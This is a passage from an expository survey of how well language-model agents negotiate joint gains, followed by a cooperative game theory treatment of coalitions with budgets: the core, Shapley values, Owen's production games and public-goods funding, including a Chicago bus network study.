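To trade concessions, an agent needs some idea of what matters most to the other side. To test whether a model could infer this, Li and colleagues gave a single model the finished conversations from their experiment and asked it about the parties' preferences. It identified the other party's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the shared interest only 36.9% of the time.

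The model also tended to attribute its assigned priorities to others. When Li and colleagues gave it the same priorities as the party it was judging, it correctly identified that party's top priority in 66.6% of cases. When they gave it the reverse priorities, its accuracy on the same conversations fell to 51.6%.

But knowing the other side's preferences better may not be enough to find trades that benefit both sides. The agents lost 20.0% of the joint value in the half of the negotiations where the model estimated preferences more accurately, compared with 21.3% in the other half.

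In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, colour and warranty. The buyer had a price limit, such as $45,000 for a sedan, but no budget to divide among several purchases. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The table shows average utilities in the agreed deals, on a scale from 0 (no deal) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal), with 100 trials per row.

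| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and slightly hurt the seller. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood these priorities, but they tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 depending on whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred car model or interior. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

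Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could identify preferences but could not use them strategically, which is fair with respect to the informed agent's own interests. However, the cooperative models predict the joint outcome, and the information did improve that. In a second set of trials, informing both sides reduced the average distance from the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The distance from the Nash solution was much larger and hardly changed (0.240 before and 0.228 after). These agents therefore came closer to an efficient deal than to the division of gains that Nash predicts.

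Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before making an offer, to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return. The requirement did not bring the agreements closer to the frontier. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

In AgenticPay, by contrast, estimating the other side's limit and planning a response seemed to help. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from agents based on Qwen3-VL-32B, the overall score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Because the score also rewards even and early deals, these drops do not show how much of the step's benefit came from greater efficiency.

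### Why the results differ

The table compares the seven studies. The percentages use different benchmarks, so they do not rank the models across studies.

| Study | Models | Limits on money or goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, September 2026 | Two unnamed families | No budget | 79.5% of joint value, against 75.9% for a random acceptable deal |
| Sajja and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol | Customer has a budget and keeps savings | Some deals on the frontier without uncertainty; often poor with high uncertainty |
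| Feng and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4 and others | Stock of resources and a bidding budget | No comparison with the frontier |
| Zhu and colleagues (PieArena), 2026 | 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | No budget | 75–96% of joint surplus without added steps |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models | Maximum willingness to pay, but no cash budget | 57–67% of joint surplus |
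| Cosentino and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-235B | Limit on the price | 0.05–0.10 from the frontier |
| Qian and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fixed stock of chips | 42–69% of the maximum gain |

The choice of model matters. In PieArena, models' average results in the same negotiation ranged from 75% to 96%. But a stronger model is not always better at finding joint gains, and the difficulty of the game also matters. GPT-5.4 lost at least a third of the surplus in AgenticPay, while the older GPT-5 lost only 4% in the easier job negotiation. Li and colleagues do not name their models, so weak models could explain some of their poor results. Sajja and colleagues tested the newest models in the table, and those models still failed under uncertainty, so the problem had not disappeared by August 2026.

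Private information explains part of the shortfall. Revealing both sides' priorities brought the car deals more than a third closer to the frontier. But GPT-5 came close to the frontier in the job negotiation even though neither side could see the other's preferences, so good deals are possible with private information.

The number of issues seems to matter less than how hard they are to evaluate. Liang and Xu's agents, who negotiated only a quantity and a payment, realized 95.4% of the surplus before discounting for delay. Yet the best models did equally well on a job offer with at least six terms, while the agents in *Mind or Message?* did badly with five. In the catering game, the same models made efficient contracts when deliveries were certain and much worse ones when they had to allow for spoilage and changing prices.

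A preference for equal splits could also cause waste if agents apply it to each issue separately. Suppose one issue is worth 60 points to agent 1 and 20 to agent 2, and another is worth 20 to agent 1 and 60 to agent 2. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 40 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, both get 60, so meeting halfway wastes a third of the possible total. This preference is unlikely to be the main cause of waste in AgenticPay or the car sale, since many of those deals were far from equal. Researchers could test this explanation by counting how often agents settle on the middle option for each issue.

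Natural language does not seem to be the main obstacle either. GPT-4o missed 31% to 46% of the possible gain in the chip game, which had no messages, while GPT-5 did well in a job negotiation in free text. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, removing messages slightly reduced the realized surplus.

A more likely cause is that agents do not compare enough possible deals. The programs that outperformed language models in the chip and catering games searched for offers that met an explicit target or had the highest expected gain. A language-model agent could use a similar tool to list all the packages it values equally, then offer the one the other side seems most likely to prefer. This would not reduce the agent's own gain and could benefit the other side considerably.

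An agent that correctly calculates what an offer is worth can still fail to look for a better one. In PieArena's negotiations between different models, o4-mini calculated payoffs correctly 95.8% of the time and Grok 3 only 15.3%. But in the job negotiation between copies of the same model, o4-mini realized 78.0% of the possible joint gain and Grok 3 realized 85.4%.

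## Pooling budgets when the gains can be paid out in money

Two agents who fail to reach a deal must each act alone, but with three or more, some can make a deal and leave the others out. How much an agent can demand then depends on what every possible group could achieve without it. Budgets determine which purchases each group can afford.

### What each coalition can earn

Suppose a second buyer, who values Aruna's house at £60,000, joins the negotiation, and both buyers have plenty of cash. A coalition is any group of agents that can act together. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most its members can gain without help from anyone else. Aruna and Mohan can gain £20,000, and Aruna and the second buyer can gain £10,000. All three together can gain only £20,000, because there is only one house. No one can gain anything alone, and the two buyers can gain nothing without Aruna.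 A single number is enough to describe what each coalition can achieve, because its members can divide the gain in any way by paying each other.

A division is in the core if no coalition can improve on it. This is the case when the payments add up to the value of the whole group and every coalition S gets at least v(S) in total. Aruna and Mohan must therefore get the whole £20,000 between them, which leaves nothing for the second buyer. Aruna must get at least £10,000, or the second buyer could outbid Mohan. The price can therefore be anything from £60,000 to £70,000, and the second buyer's presence raises the lowest possible price by £10,000.

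*The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2010) studies a way to narrow this range using Nash's idea. Two parties who trade split equally whatever they gain beyond their outside options, meaning what each could get from other available deals. Aruna's outside option is £10,000 and Mohan's is zero, so they split the remaining £10,000 equally and settle on £65,000.

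The Shapley value takes a different approach. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, in random order, and pays each agent the average amount it adds to the value of those who came before. Bhagat, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *The Shapley Value in Knapsack Budgeted Games*, list four properties that only this rule has:

- It pays out the full value of the group.
- Two agents who always add the same amount get the same payment.
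- An agent who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two games are combined into one, each agent's payments add up.

In the house sale, the Shapley value gives Aruna £11,667, Mohan £6,667 and the second buyer £1,667. The second buyer adds £10,000 in only one of the six orders in which the three could join, when Aruna comes first and Mohan last. This division is not in the core, because Aruna and Mohan get £18,333 between them and could have £20,000 without the second buyer. A group, including one made up of language-model agents, could agree in advance to use the Shapley value to reward contributions. But once the agents start making side deals, they can defend only a division that is in the core.

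### When a stable division exists

The core can be empty. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition under which it is not. The condition can be explained with a timetable in which each agent can divide one day of work among several coalitions. A coalition whose members all work together for half the day earns half its value. The core is nonempty if and only if no timetable lets the agents earn more in total than they would by all working together for the whole day.

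Suppose three agents earn nothing alone, 10 in any pair and 12 all together. If each pair works for half a day, every agent works a full day and the total is 15. This is more than 12, so the core is empty. The same result follows from adding up the 10 that each pair could demand. The sum is 30 and counts every agent twice, so the three agents would need 15 between them.

If agents cannot pay each other, a similar condition still guarantees a core, but Martínez Mori and Toriello note that it is no longer necessary.

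The condition is hard to use in large groups. Vazirani (2023) points out in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* that the theorem has had no useful consequences for algorithms, and that the calculation needs a separate variable for every coalition. Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions. Looking at where the values come from is more practical.

### Putting a price on pooled resources

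*On the core of linear production games* (Owen, 1975) models agents who pool resources to make products that they sell at fixed prices. Production is linear, so twice the resources make twice the products. Owen proved that the core of such a game is never empty, and that setting suitable prices for the resources and paying each agent for what it contributed gives a division in the core.

Suppose that planting a field with wheat costs 1 and the crop sells for 3, while planting it with vegetables costs 3 and the crop sells for 7. Agents can plant part of a field, and money they do not spend on planting is worth nothing. They own the following:

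| | Fields | Money | Value alone | Payment at Owen's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 6 | 10 | – | 26 |

Together they do best by planting four fields of wheat and two of vegetables, which sell for 26. One more unit of money would let them switch half a field from wheat to vegetables and earn 2 more, so the price of money is 2. By a similar calculation, the price of a field is 1. Each agent receives the value of its resources at these prices. In general, if resource k has price y_k and agent i brings an amount b_ik of it, the agent receives

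x_i = y_1·b_i1 + y_2·b_i2 + …

At these prices, the resources for a field of wheat are worth 1 + 1·2 = 3, and those for a field of vegetables are worth 1 + 3·2 = 7. No coalition can therefore sell its crops for more than its own resources are worth, and its members already receive that amount. With more products, some might sell for less than their resources are worth, but none could sell for more, so the argument works for any linear production game.

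Money is valuable here only while it is scarce. With less than 6 in total, the agents would plant only wheat and leave some land empty, so each unit of money would earn 3 and the fields nothing. With more than 18, they would plant vegetables everywhere and have money left over. A field would then earn 7 and money nothing. If agent 3 had 15 instead of 6, its payment at Owen's prices would fall from 12 to zero. (If the agents could keep unspent money at full value, its price would never fall below 1.)

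Owen's division is often only one of many in the core. With a budget of 15, agent 3 could get as much as 30 of the total of 42, since agents 1 and 2 could earn only 12 without its money. Owen also showed that adding more and more copies of every agent shrinks the core to the divisions that market prices support. With 15 copies of this group, even if any one rich agent left, the others could still plant vegetables everywhere, so no rich agent could get anything in the core.

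The method also works with resources other than money or land. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three data-centre operators who invest in a shared solar plant. Each operator's resource is its hourly demand for electricity, and none has a budget limit. The method puts a higher price on demand in hours when using the plant's power saves the group more. With a government subsidy, the plant is worth $30.113 million to the three operators, who receive $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million. Three separate plants would be worth $30.102 million. Cooperation adds about $11,000 because the ups and downs in the operators' workloads offset each other only slightly. Dividing the value took a single optimization for the whole group, without calculating what each pair could earn.

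### One item that any two agents can buy

Owen's proof fails if the agents must buy whole units. In Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, agents pool their budgets to pay for indivisible items and then divide the value. The budgets are like grants that the agents may spend only on projects. Unspent money is worth nothing, but the agents can share the projects' earnings as they like.

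In one example, three agents each have a budget of 2, and an item costs 4 and is worth 4. A single agent cannot afford it, but any two can. All three together have 6, which still buys only one item, so the third agent's money adds nothing.

If the item were divisible, the group could buy one and a half units, worth 6. Each unit of money would earn 1, so each agent would get 2, and no pair could do better on its own. With whole units, each pair can still get 4 on its own, but the whole group has only 4 to share instead of 6, so the core is empty.

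Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree to buy the item and split the gain equally, taking 2 each. Agent 3 can offer agent 2 a payment of 2.50 to switch partners, keeping 1.50 for itself. Agent 1, now left with nothing, can offer agent 3 more than 1.50, and so on. Whatever deal the agents make, someone can make one of them a better offer. The core therefore does not predict who will end up with the item, although binding contracts would stop the cycle after the first deal.

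Teams of two can cause the same problem. Vazirani describes a tennis club that enters pairs in a tournament and shares the winnings. In mixed doubles, every team has one woman and one man, and a stable division always exists. If any two players can form a team, a stable division exists only if the club could not earn more, on paper, by letting players belong half to one team and half to another. Three players who earn the same in any pair do not meet this condition, and neither do the three agents with budgets of 2. Bateni and colleagues show that the same condition determines whether a network of bargainers has a stable outcome when each can sign only one contract.

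Lee and colleagues deal with an empty core by letting the agents split into several coalitions and requiring only that no part of a coalition wants to break away from it. A pair that buys the item and leaves the third agent out meets this requirement, however the pair divides the 4. Some arrangement always meets it, because agents acting alone have nobody to break away from. But an outsider can still lure a member away, as agent 3 would try to do.

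Even this weaker kind of stability can reduce the total earned. In the earlier case, where any pair earns 10 and all three agents together earn 12, the whole group is unstable, so the best stable arrangement is one pair and one agent alone. This loses nearly 17% of the possible total.

### Money without projects

In another example from the same paper, agents 1 and 2 each have a budget of 1, and agent 3 has a budget of 10. Agents 1 and 2 each own a large project that costs 10 and is worth 8. Either of them can also run a small project that costs 2 and is worth 2. Agent 3 has no projects.

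No agent can earn anything alone. Agents 1 and 2 can together fund the small project, which is worth 2. Agent 3 and either owner can fund that owner's large project, which is worth 8. Together the three agents have 12, which pays for one large project and the small one, for a total value of 10.

Agent 3 and agent 1 must get at least 8 between them, so agent 2 can get at most 2. Agent 1 can also get at most 2, by the same reasoning. Agent 3 must therefore get at least 6 of the 10, although it has no projects of its own. It can get at most 8, because the two owners can earn 2 without it.

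For the Shapley value, consider the six orders in which the agents could join:

| Order | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 7/3 | 7/3 | 16/3 |

Agent 3 gets 16/3, or about 5.33, which is less than the 6 it must get in the core. Agent 3 and either owner together get 23/3, which is 1/3 less than the 8 they could earn without the other owner.

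The core and the Shapley value give different answers because they treat the owners' rivalry differently. Both large projects need agent 3's money, but there is enough for only one, so agent 3 can threaten each owner with funding the other. The core reflects this threat in full. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which agent 3 joins first and adds nothing, because money is useless until someone brings a project. An arbitrator who wants to reward both money and ideas might prefer the Shapley value, but the agents would have to commit to the result before agent 3 approached either owner.

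Agent 3's power comes from being the only source of money. If a fourth agent with a budget of 10 joined, the group could fund all three projects, for a total of 18. The core would then include a division in which agents 1 and 2 get 8 each, the new agent gets 2 and agent 3 gets nothing.

The core is also fragile in this example. It disappears if agent 3 has one unit of money more or less:

| Agent 3's budget | Agent 3 and one owner earn | All three earn | Agent 3's payment in the core | Agent 3's Shapley value |
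|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | Core is empty | 4.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 to 8 | 5.33 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | Core is empty | 6.00 |

If agent 3 has a budget of 11, it can fund a large project and the small one with either owner, so neither owner is essential. A core allocation would therefore give each owner nothing, but the two owners could earn 2 together, so the core is empty. With a budget of 9, agent 3 and one owner can also earn as much as the whole group. The Shapley value rises steadily with agent 3's budget, so it is a more useful guide than the core if a small change in money should not upset the whole agreement.

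### Choosing a division in larger groups

The nucleolus is a compromise between the two. It makes the smallest margin by which any coalition gets more than it could earn alone as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It always lies in the core if the core is not empty. In the last example, with a budget of 10, it gives the owners 4/3 each and agent 3 the remaining 22/3 (about 7.33), which is two units more than agent 3's Shapley value. In the house sale, it gives the same price as Nash's solution, £65,000.

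Lee and colleagues compared the two rules in computer-generated games with 2 to 30 agents and 50 items. In half the games, coalitions could pool their members' full allowances. In the other half, a coalition could use only half its members' combined allowance for any item that several of them could buy, as a public funding programme might cap each applicant's award. The program searched for the most valuable way to divide the agents into stable coalitions, and formed 146 coalitions with at least two members.

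The Shapley value was in the core for 118 of them. These included all 98 pairs, as expected, because the Shapley value splits the surplus equally between two agents. It was outside the core for all 17 coalitions with seven to nine members. The violations were less than 0.24% of the coalition's value, so a subgroup might not bother to leave. The results come from one random game for each size and pooling rule, and games with fewer or more expensive items could produce larger violations.

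Requiring stability reduced total earnings only slightly. In the game with eight agents and full pooling, the whole group could earn 5,609, but the core was empty, so no division of that total was stable. Two stable coalitions of four together earned 5,606.

Large groups also make the calculations harder. Finding the value of even one coalition means choosing the best set of whole items within a budget, which is a hard problem called the knapsack problem. With 30 agents and restricted pooling, the program evaluated only 766 of the roughly 1.07 billion coalitions and found a stable arrangement within 1% of the best possible value. For up to 16 agents, it could prove that its arrangement was the best.

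Bhagat and colleagues study a related problem in which the agents are the items and share one budget, such as the limited number of places on the field for a sports team. Suppose three players have skill levels of 5, 4 and 3, only two can play, and a team's value is the total skill of its best two players. Under the Shapley value, they receive 4, 3 and 2. The third player receives a share without playing because the team would need them if one of the others were missing.

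Calculating the Shapley value in these games is hard in general, since a direct calculation must consider every coalition. Bhagat and colleagues group coalitions of the same size to which a new agent would add the same amount, then count the coalitions in each group instead of evaluating them one by one. The running time grows only with the square of the number of agents but very quickly with the size of the budget, so the method suits a large pool of candidates for a few places. For larger values, they round the numbers and accept a limited error.

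### When budgets cap the side payments

So far, budgets have limited what a coalition can buy, while the agents could divide the gains freely. In a sale, the budget also limits how much of the gain a buyer can pass on. Suppose Mohan, who values the house at £70,000, can pay only £55,000, and the second buyer can pay the full £60,000. The second buyer then gets the house for between £55,000 and £60,000. The total gain is £10,000 instead of £20,000, because Mohan cannot outbid the second buyer even though he values the house more.

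Bichler and Waldherr (2018), in *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers*, show that such a limit can also leave the core empty. Their research began with a market for fishing rights in New South Wales, where fishers wanted to trade packages of rights. In their example, two sellers each offer one item that they have no use for themselves. Buyer 1 wants both items and values the pair at 10. Buyer 2 wants only one and values either at 4. Both buyers value unspent money at its full amount.

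If both buyers have enough cash, buyer 1 can pay each seller 4. Buyer 2 cannot offer more than that without losing money, so the outcome is in the core. If buyer 1 has only 3 and buyer 2 has only 2, the core is empty, because in every outcome some coalition can do better by making its own deal. When buyer 1 gets both items, at least one seller receives 1.50 or less. Buyer 2 can offer that seller 1.75, which makes both of them better off. When buyer 2 gets an item, the sellers receive at most 2 in total, so buyer 1 can offer them 3 for both items, divided so that each seller gains.

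Buyer 1 gains at least 7 from the pair, more than enough to keep both sellers from leaving, but it has no cash left to pay them. One more unit of money would solve the problem, because buyer 1 could then pay each seller 2 and buyer 2 could not beat this. Cutting buyer 2's budget to 1.50 would also work. Whether an agreement is stable therefore depends on the buyers' relative budgets as well as on how much they value the goods.

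Even when a core outcome exists, its total gain can be much smaller than the largest possible. In another of Bichler and Waldherr's examples, each buyer wants one item. Buyer 1 values it at 10 but has only 1 to spend, while buyer 2 values it at 9 and has enough money. Seller 1 will accept any price above zero, and seller 2 wants at least 4. The total gain is largest, at 15, when buyer 1 buys from seller 1 and buyer 2 buys from seller 2. But buyer 1 can pay seller 1 at most 1, and buyer 2 would rather pay seller 1, say, 3 than pay seller 2 at least 4. In the core, buyer 2 therefore buys from seller 1 and buyer 1 gets nothing, for a total gain of 9.

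Budgets also make core outcomes much harder to find. Without budgets, one can first find the most valuable allocation, which is already hard if the buyers want packages, and then look for prices that support it. With budgets, these steps cannot be separated, because the most valuable allocation may be unstable at every price the buyers can afford. One has to search through allocations and prices together and, for each candidate, check every deal that a coalition could make instead. Bichler and Waldherr prove that finding the best core outcome belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the knapsack problem.

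Budget limits cause difficulty even when preferences are simple. *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl, 2022) studies markets in which each buyer wants only one item. Without budget limits, a simple auction with rising prices finds the best core outcome, and buyers have no reason to lie. With hard budgets, no procedure can guarantee both a core outcome and honest bidding, and finding the best core outcome is as hard as the knapsack problem even if buyers report truthfully.

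In practice, an organizer can settle for less than full stability. Bichler and Waldherr solved realistic cases by checking only small coalitions, which are the easiest for participants to arrange. If the core is empty, the organizer can choose the outcome that minimizes the most any coalition could gain by leaving. Participants may then stay if finding partners and negotiating a separate deal would cost them more than they would gain.

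## Paying for shared goods when no one can be compensated

A budget can limit how much of a gain one agent passes on to another, and with shared goods, agents often cannot pass on any. A rider who gets better bus service cannot give part of the improvement to a rider whose line has closed, and the law may forbid a transit agency from paying people to accept its plan. The group can then win an agent's support only by changing what it funds.

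Martínez Mori and Toriello model this problem with linear production games without transferable utility. As in Owen's games, agents pool their resources and production is linear, but the products are shared goods, not crops that the group sells for money. A plan lists the amount x_j of each good j. If agent i values a unit of good j at v_ij, its utility is

u_i = v_i1·x_1 + v_i2·x_2 + …

A coalition can carry out any plan that its members' budgets cover, and unspent money is worth nothing. A plan is in the core, or stable, if no coalition can fund a plan that makes every member of the coalition better off. In the running example, the three standard rules select from the stable plans.

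### A threat to leave the bus agency

In the bus example, one suburban rider needs the long line, while two downtown riders can use either line. Each of the three pays $1. To quantify the threat, suppose that running the long line at a frequency of 1 costs $3 and running the short line at the same frequency costs $1. Suppose also that each rider's utility is the total frequency of the lines that rider can use.

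| Spending on the long and short lines | Suburban rider | Each downtown rider |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00, $0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $1.50, $1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $1.00, $2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| $0, $3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

The downtown riders can get 2 each by running the short line with their own $2, so they will reject any plan that spends more than $1.50 on the long line. The suburban rider can get 0.33 alone, so will reject any plan that spends less than $1 on the long line. Stable plans therefore spend between $1 and $1.50 on it. Because the downtown riders could leave, the suburban rider gets at most half the service that the agency could have provided, even if nobody leaves.

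Martínez Mori and Toriello mention two real cases of such threats: St. George, Louisiana, which separated from Baton Rouge, and the Atlanta suburb of Buckhead, which came close to seceding. An outside subsidy can weaken the threat if riders who leave lose the subsidy. In the example, the subsidy would have to add $3, as much as all the fares combined, to make spending everything on the long line stable.

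In the model, a coalition that leaves benefits only from the shared goods it funds itself. But if the downtown riders left and the suburban rider spent $1 on the long line, the downtown riders might still be able to use it, which would give them 2.33 each instead of 2. They would then reject any plan that spent more than $1 on the long line, and the suburban rider would gain nothing from cooperation.

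### Why a stable plan exists if nobody dislikes a good

Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the core is never empty if no agent dislikes any of the goods. The proof uses the timetables from the Bondareva–Shapley condition, in which each agent divides one day among several coalitions. Suppose every agent has a target utility, and every coalition in some timetable could reach its members' targets with its own money. The proof shows that the whole group could then reach all the targets at once:

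1. Take the plan that each coalition would use, scale it down to the fraction of the day that the coalition works together, and add up the results.
2. The group can afford this combined plan. Each coalition's scaled plan costs at most the same fraction of its members' budgets, and each agent's fractions add up to one day, so the calculation counts every budget exactly once.
3. Each agent reaches its target from the goods that its own coalitions fund. It also experiences the goods that other coalitions fund, and these cannot lower its utility if it dislikes none of them.

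A game with this property is called balanced, and Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced game has a nonempty core. The theorem also holds when an agent dislikes a good, provided that every plan any coalition can afford is worth at least zero to that agent. This could happen if the disliked good always comes with something the agent likes more than it dislikes the good.

Scarf's theorem does not give a quick way to find a stable plan. Combining what the agents would fund on their own may not produce one. In the running example, both agents would rather put all the money into C than follow the combined plan.

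The proof also requires divisible goods, because its first step scales plans down. Suppose three agents have a budget of 1 each, and goods X, Y and Z cost 2 each. Agent 1 values them at 2, 1 and 0, agent 2 at 0, 2 and 1, and agent 3 at 1, 0 and 2. If the goods are indivisible, the group can buy only one. If it buys X, agents 2 and 3 can leave and buy Z, which both prefer. If it buys Z, agents 1 and 2 can leave and buy Y, and if it buys Y, agents 1 and 3 can leave and buy X, so no purchase is stable. If the goods are divisible, the group can buy half a unit of each, which gives every agent 1.5. No pair can give both its members more than 4/3, so this plan is stable.

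### When one agent dislikes what the others want

Even with divisible goods, a single disliked good can leave the core empty. In an example by Martínez Mori and Toriello, three agents each have a budget of 1 and can fund two goods at a price of 1 per unit. Agents 1 and 2 value good 1 at 2/3 and good 2 at 1/3, while agent 3 values them at −2/3 and 1/3.

If the group spends x on good 1 and the remaining 3 − x on good 2, agents 1 and 2 each get a utility of 1 + x/3, and agent 3 gets 1 − x. Agents 1 and 2 could leave together, spend their 2 on good 1 and get 4/3 each, so they will stay only if x is at least 1. Agent 3 could spend its own money on good 2 and get 1/3, so it will stay only if x is at most 2/3. No plan meets both conditions.

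The existence proof fails at its third step. If agents 1 and 2 work together all day and agent 3 works alone, the combined plan contains two units of good 1 and one of good 2. Agent 3 gets −1 instead of its target of 1/3, because the goods the others funded also affect it.

Side payments would solve the problem. Suppose the utilities are sums of money and agent 3 has some cash outside its budget. The group could spend everything on good 2, which is worth 1 to each agent, and agent 3 could pay the other two 1/3 each. The three agents would end up with 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, the same amounts they could get by leaving.

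A stable plan would exist if agent 3 disliked good 1 less, valuing it at −1/3 or higher, because agent 3 could then tolerate the one unit that the others insist on. In the original example, a subsidy of 0.25 available only to the whole group would also make a stable plan possible. The group could then spend 0.75 on good 1 and 2.5 on good 2. Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that similar tastes overall are not enough, because adding more copies of good 2 makes the agents' valuations as similar as one likes by a standard measure but leaves the conflict over good 1.

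The result also depends on whether leaving protects agent 3 from good 1. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called core fair share, which assumes that after a coalition leaves, the others spend the rest of the money in the way that is worst for that coalition. Agent 3 then gains nothing by leaving, since agents 1 and 2 could still fund two units of good 1. One plan passes this test, with 2 spent on good 1 and 1 on good 2, and it gives the agents utilities of 5/3, 5/3 and −1. The agents would fund the same plan if they acted separately.

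The appropriate test depends on the good. For example, a suburb that secedes may stop paying for a stadium it does not want, but it will still hear the planes from a new airport.

### Looking for a coalition that would leave

Anyone can show that a plan is unstable by naming a coalition and another plan that its members can afford and all prefer, and others can check this quickly. Showing that a plan is stable requires ruling out every coalition, and a large group has far too many to check one by one.

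Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that checking stability is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). The result holds even if money is the only resource, all goods cost the same, every agent has a budget of 1 and nobody dislikes any of the goods.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a funding game. Suppose a theatre has n writers, n directors and n actors, and a list of trios who are willing to work together. The puzzle is to decide whether some n of these trios include everyone exactly once. The game has one agent for each person and one for each trio. A proposed plan spends all the money on a good that everyone likes a little. The values are set so that a coalition can do better only if it contains all the people and exactly n trios that solve the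 puzzle. Any fast method for checking whether a plan is stable would therefore also solve the puzzle fast.

This limit applies to a language-model agent as much as to a city council. A faster negotiator can handle larger groups but cannot guarantee finding every objection. Opponents of a plan face the same difficulty and may fail to notice that they could do better together. Defections may still be likely, because many coalitions, such as the two downtown riders, are easy to find. A group could respond by adopting a plan unless someone presents a coalition and an affordable alternative before a deadline, which puts the burden on the objectors, whose claim is easy to check.

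### Bus service in Chicago

Martínez Mori and Toriello applied the model to 499 bus lines, with Chicago's 77 community areas as the agents. They used 70,524 ride-hailing trips from July 1, 2024, as the passenger demand, leaving out trips to and from the two airports. Each rider pays $1 in each direction, and an area's budget is the total fare from trips that start or end there.

A line has its full value to a rider if both ends of the trip are within 400 metres of a stop. Beyond that, the value depends on the longer of the two walks and falls to zero at 1,600 metres. A line's value to an area is the average of its values to the area's riders. The frequency of a line is the money spent on it divided by its length. No line has negative value to any area, so a stable plan must exist.

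They considered two goals that transit agencies often have to balance. The coverage goal is to make the worst-served area as well off as possible. The ridership goal is to maximize the areas' average utility, weighted by their budgets. For each goal, a program first found the best plan ignoring stability. In each of 100 rounds, it then looked for a coalition that could do better alone, added a constraint to rule out that coalition's objection, and solved the problem again.

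The first coverage plan ran a wide network of suburban lines. Once the program required each area to get at least what it could get alone, the plan dropped some of these lines and ran more buses downtown. Later, six neighbouring areas in the north of the city formed a coalition to demand better service along their shared corridor. The first ridership plan put all the money into a single downtown line. In a later round, twelve areas on the South Side and Far South Side objected that the network was too sparse.

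| Goal | Effect of the stability constraints on the goal | Best-served quarter of riders | What coalitions could still gain after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Worst-served area loses | Large gain | About 1.5 times their current utility |
| Ridership | Weighted average falls | Large loss | About twice their current utility |

When the agency's goal is coverage, requiring stability thus works against the people it most wants to help, because areas that contribute a lot of money can demand better service for themselves. When the goal is ridership, requiring stability takes service away from the riders who had the most of it and spreads it more widely.

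The final plans are still not in the core, because some coalitions could have improved every member's utility by the factors in the table. The search for new constraints stalled after 20 to 30 rounds. The study therefore shows what happens as an agency removes the most serious objections, and full stability could have different effects.

The results also depend on the data and the utility functions. Ride-hailing customers tend to be young and wealthy, and their trips are concentrated in the north of the city, which gives northern areas larger budgets in the model. Real bus fares might distribute bargaining power differently. Linear utilities treat a tenth bus per hour as worth as much as the first. Martínez Mori and Toriello say this assumption is part of the reason the best-served riders get orders of magnitude more than the rest.

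### Donors who want every charity funded

In the bus model, one line can replace another. In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) study the opposite case, in which donors treat charities as perfect complements. One donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C. Another has $100 and supports C and D. Each donor's utility is the smallest amount received by any of the charities they support, which is Leontief utility applied to shared goods. The donors have already set the money aside, so keeping it is worth nothing to them.

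| Method | A | B | C | D | Donor 1's utility | Donor 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for all charities | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Each donor splits its gift equally | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Each donor responds to the other's gifts | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The first method spends $150 of donor 1's money on a charity that donor 1 does not support. Under the second, donor 2 gives $50 to C, which already has plenty. If donor 2 knows about donor 1's gifts, it will give all $100 to D. The result is an equilibrium because neither donor can do better by moving its own money.

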